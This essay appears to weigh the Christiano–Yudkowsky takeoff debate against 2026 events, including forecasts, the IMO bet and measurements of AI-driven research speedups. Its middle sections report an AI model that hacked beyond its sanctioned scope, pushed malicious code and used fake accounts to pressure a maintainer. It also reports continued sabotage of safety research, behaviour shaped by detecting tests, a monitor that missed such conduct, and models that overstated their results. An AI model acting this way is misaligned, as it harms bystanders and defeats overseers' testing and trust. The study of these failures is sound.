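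People also need to be able to trust the AIs that do safety research. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, for this. It found that neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and that both refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models had. But Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that was already under way, and the testers couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

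Christiano's argument therefore holds for safety research with clearly measurable results, but it is weaker for judging whether an AI's good behaviour is genuine, which people most need to get right before the critical try.

### The July 2026 incident

A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could teach developers or move governments to act. A small one occurred in July 2026, while UK AISI was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

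According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the testers also hadn't told the models to stay off the internet.

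Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained its conduct by replaying the situation without access to the real internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 samples.

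Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Developers therefore can't infer how a model will act during a long task from its answers to moral questions. Monitoring is harder too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

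This supports Christiano's claim that people can learn about alignment before the critical try. A serious failure appeared in a system too weak to cause a catastrophe, and researchers could reproduce it and vary the conditions. UK AISI then improved its security, sandboxing and monitoring, and stopped giving models open internet access by default in its hacking tests. Anthropic investigated four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet during tests meant to be offline. It used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

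It is harder to tell whether newer models have improved. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that they were testing its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust its results. Such awareness is increasing, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's analysis found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three recent predecessors. If models behave well because they recognise a test, developers will learn less from each round of testing. This is close to what Yudkowsky warned about, and it has happened without a sudden jump in capability.

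Learning was also slow compared with the pace of releases. UK AISI published its investigation on 23 October, nearly three months after the incident. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The timing doesn't show that Anthropic did this because of the incident, and UK AISI later included Mythos 5.1 in its replays.

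## What has happened since, and whom does it favour?

In the 2021 conversations Christiano made several forecasts that people can now check, most of them about money. He expected AI coding assistants, which then earned less than $10 million a year, to improve smoothly, and he expected investment in AI to grow toward trillions of dollars. He thought the chip designer Nvidia would lose ground to other companies with a stake in AI. He also expected AI to move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. Yudkowsky committed to less, since almost any path for coding tools fitted his view, but he did expect economic growth to stay near its trend.

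### Revenue, investment and Nvidia

According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early 2026. That one product was earning at least 250 times as much as all coding assistants had in 2021, a growth rate of about 3.6-fold a year. We can't tell from two end points whether growth between them was smooth, and Claude Code had only been on sale for about a year.

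Company revenues give a better idea of the path. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. That looks like a sharp acceleration, but OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady 3–4-fold a year and Anthropic at 10-fold. If Anthropic's share of the total at the start of a year is *s*, and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows by a factor of

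3.5(1 − s) + 10s

This is about 4 when Anthropic has a tenth of the revenue and about 8 when it has 70%, although neither company has sped up. By November 2026 growth was slowing, and in the podcast *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano why, even though AI progress seemed to have become twice as fast.

Christiano's predictions about coding tools held up well, but this only slightly favours his view, because Yudkowsky had not ruled out a smooth path. Christiano was also right about investment. In November 2026 Asianet Newsable reported an International Energy Agency projection of $4 trillion in data-centre-related investment by 2030. However, that total covers the whole industry, and Yudkowsky had said an observer should start leaning towards Christiano at $50 billion for a single project.

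He was wrong about Nvidia, at least for the first four years. The company was worth about $800 billion in November 2021 and became the first to reach $5 trillion in October 2025, while Microsoft and Alphabet did not double in value. His mistake is stronger evidence about who captures the profits from AI than about takeoff.

World growth has stayed near 3%, as Yudkowsky expected. In early 2022 Christiano also suggested odds for a bet on growth, with a 25% chance of four consecutive years above 10% before 2045. No year has passed 10% yet, but 2045 is still a long way off.

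### The olympiad bet

The one formal bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned a gold medal, under the normal time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He thought a silver or bronze medal was much more likely than gold, with a chance of perhaps 20%.

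The stake was credit as a forecaster, measured in bits, rather than money. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would earn him log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits. He first suggested that if Yudkowsky won, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. He withdrew this after a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question and that a factor of about 1.05 made more sense.

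In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the bet rose to 93% and later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was correct, because both models failed on problem 6. DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's rules problem 3 counted as the hardest that year, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

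Before the result, Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that a win would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the steady scaling-up of models does. He planned to update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also warned that the bet had little bearing on his main argument, because few people had invested in theorem proving, it had little economic value, and there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate.

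Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result showed little even about mathematics. On a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 exam had no problems in the range where a new ability would have shown up. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, since they had only one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

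Yudkowsky won the bet fairly, though he had some luck in the choice of problems. The result shows that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would be good at competition mathematics, but not that the ability arrived suddenly, since AI had reached silver-medal level a year earlier.

### From contest problems to open problems

Fifteen months after both models failed on problem 6, AI was settling questions that had occupied researchers for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science that a certain logic problem takes exponentially long to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). That month OpenAI also published a faster way of multiplying large matrices, with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent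 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, was also found with AI in November.

Progress on matrix multiplication looks like a huge jump. The exponent determines how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, and between 1990 and 2024 researchers lowered the best known value from 2.3755 to 2.3713. At that pace, reaching 2.25 would have taken nearly another thousand years.

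But the exponent measures what mathematicians know, not how able an AI is. People had already proved most of what was within easy reach, so an AI slightly weaker than the best mathematicians would find almost nothing new, while a slightly stronger one could find a great deal. Even a steady rise in ability would then produce a burst of new theorems as AI passed the human level. Yudkowsky had this kind of case in mind when he argued that smooth progress in technology need not have smooth effects.

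METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that this was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, revising their earlier estimate of 5.5. At four months per doubling, models would take about two and a half years to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI would take years, not decades, to cross the human range, though it is a stretch to call that pace slow.

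The same trend does not explain the mathematical results. Olympiad contestants get about an hour and a half per problem. Fifteen months of doubling every four months would raise that to about 20 hours, but experts had spent many years on the open problems. Either AI improved much faster at mathematics than at software, or human working time is a poor guide to how hard a theorem is for an AI. The second is at least partly true, because a developer can run many copies of an AI on many famous problems and needs only some of them to succeed.

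Time horizons have other weaknesses. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR itself, concluded in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

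The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR used Anthropic's version of it to compare the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 until then. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. For comparison, progress in Go up to AlphaGo Zero was roughly 3.2 times as fast as earlier progress in the game.

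These data show a trend that steepened without a sudden leap in ability. The mathematics results also came from more than one laboratory. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and an internal Claude model found its core algorithm ten days before OpenAI released its own. Christiano predicted that rivals in crowded fields would stay close together even when progress is fast.

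### How much of AI research does AI do?

The steeper trend matters more if AI caused it. Christiano expected AI's contribution to grow for years before it matched that of human researchers.

METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's staff reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by then, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. However, different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

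Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, used METR's figures to estimate the speedup from AI alone at 1.7 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If people would make one unit of progress a year without AI, then at that speedup AI adds 0.7 units, or 41% of the total. The crossover, where AI adds as much as people do, comes at a speedup of 2. If the true overall speedup is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.32 units, or 24%. People and AI work together on most research, so nobody can separate their contributions this neatly, but on either figure AI contributes far more than a little help and less than the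 researchers do.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level supervision. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the share was 26% in August 2026, up from about 1% five months earlier. The share can rise this abruptly while the underlying ability improves steadily, because it excludes projects where AI does nine-tenths of the work and then needs more help. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

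Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

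Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On 29 November, however, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The remark came with no measurement, so the October figures deserve more weight.

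Two experiments help explain why the evidence is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, and that trend implies they had passed the best human attempts only three or four months earlier. They moved through this part of the human range quickly but without a visible jump.

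Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) gave models a harder task, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. AI evidently finds it easier to choose the next experiment well than to come up with a new idea. AI with such uneven abilities resembles the mediocre self-improver that Christiano expected to precede a great one, but these results can't show how long the mediocre stage will last.

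### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model in which takeoff can be very short even though AI improves continuously with more computing power and better algorithms. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them. He gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year and 50% that it would take less than three. His best guess was that doing all the tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as doing 20% of them. Effective compute would increase that much in 5.7 years if it grew fivefold a year, and in two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

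Davidson gave separate odds for how long AI research would take to go from 20% to 100% automation. He put about a 10% chance on less than a year and 30% on less than three years. If Anthropic's 26% means that AI research had reached 20% automation by August 2026, full automation during 2027 would be near the fast end of his range. Lifland and colleagues report that his latest model, which is much simpler, gives superintelligence in about a year. That result depends on the assumption that better software can sustain the feedback loop without more chips.

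Lifland and colleagues now think that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. After METR's report, they judged the AI-driven speedup to be five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance. This is a large change to base mainly on one heavily redacted study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten,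 but he puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

In a November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

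Christiano's own odds have moved towards a fast takeoff. In 2022 he put the chance of one at about 30%. A commenter on the 2026 reassessment of "AGI Ruin" reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave slow takeoff, by his four-year test, only a 40% chance. That leaves 60% for a fast one, a bigger shift than he had said an olympiad gold would cause. The report is second-hand, but what Christiano told Patel in November also suggests that he now thinks a fast takeoff more likely. Speaking for himself, though he had recently joined OpenAI's board, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Superintelligence that soon would leave little time for a four-year doubling first.

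He always forecast an intelligence explosion. He has changed his mind about how soon it could come relative to AI's effects on the rest of the economy, but he has not adopted Yudkowsky's reasons.

Some readers doubt that any of this tests his 2018 claim yet. One forum commenter argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense has not begun, because nobody has seen either doubling or much effect on world output, so there has been little chance to learn whether it will be slow. Another replied that it has begun, but unevenly, since AI speeds up programming and mathematics but still lacks many ordinary human abilities. The first answered that Christiano had predicted a world already transformed before the most powerful AI arrives, so a takeoff under way in today's economy would be fast in his sense. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen says he would drop the words "fast" and "slow" because he finds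 the concepts unclear and the various definitions, including Christiano's, not very natural.
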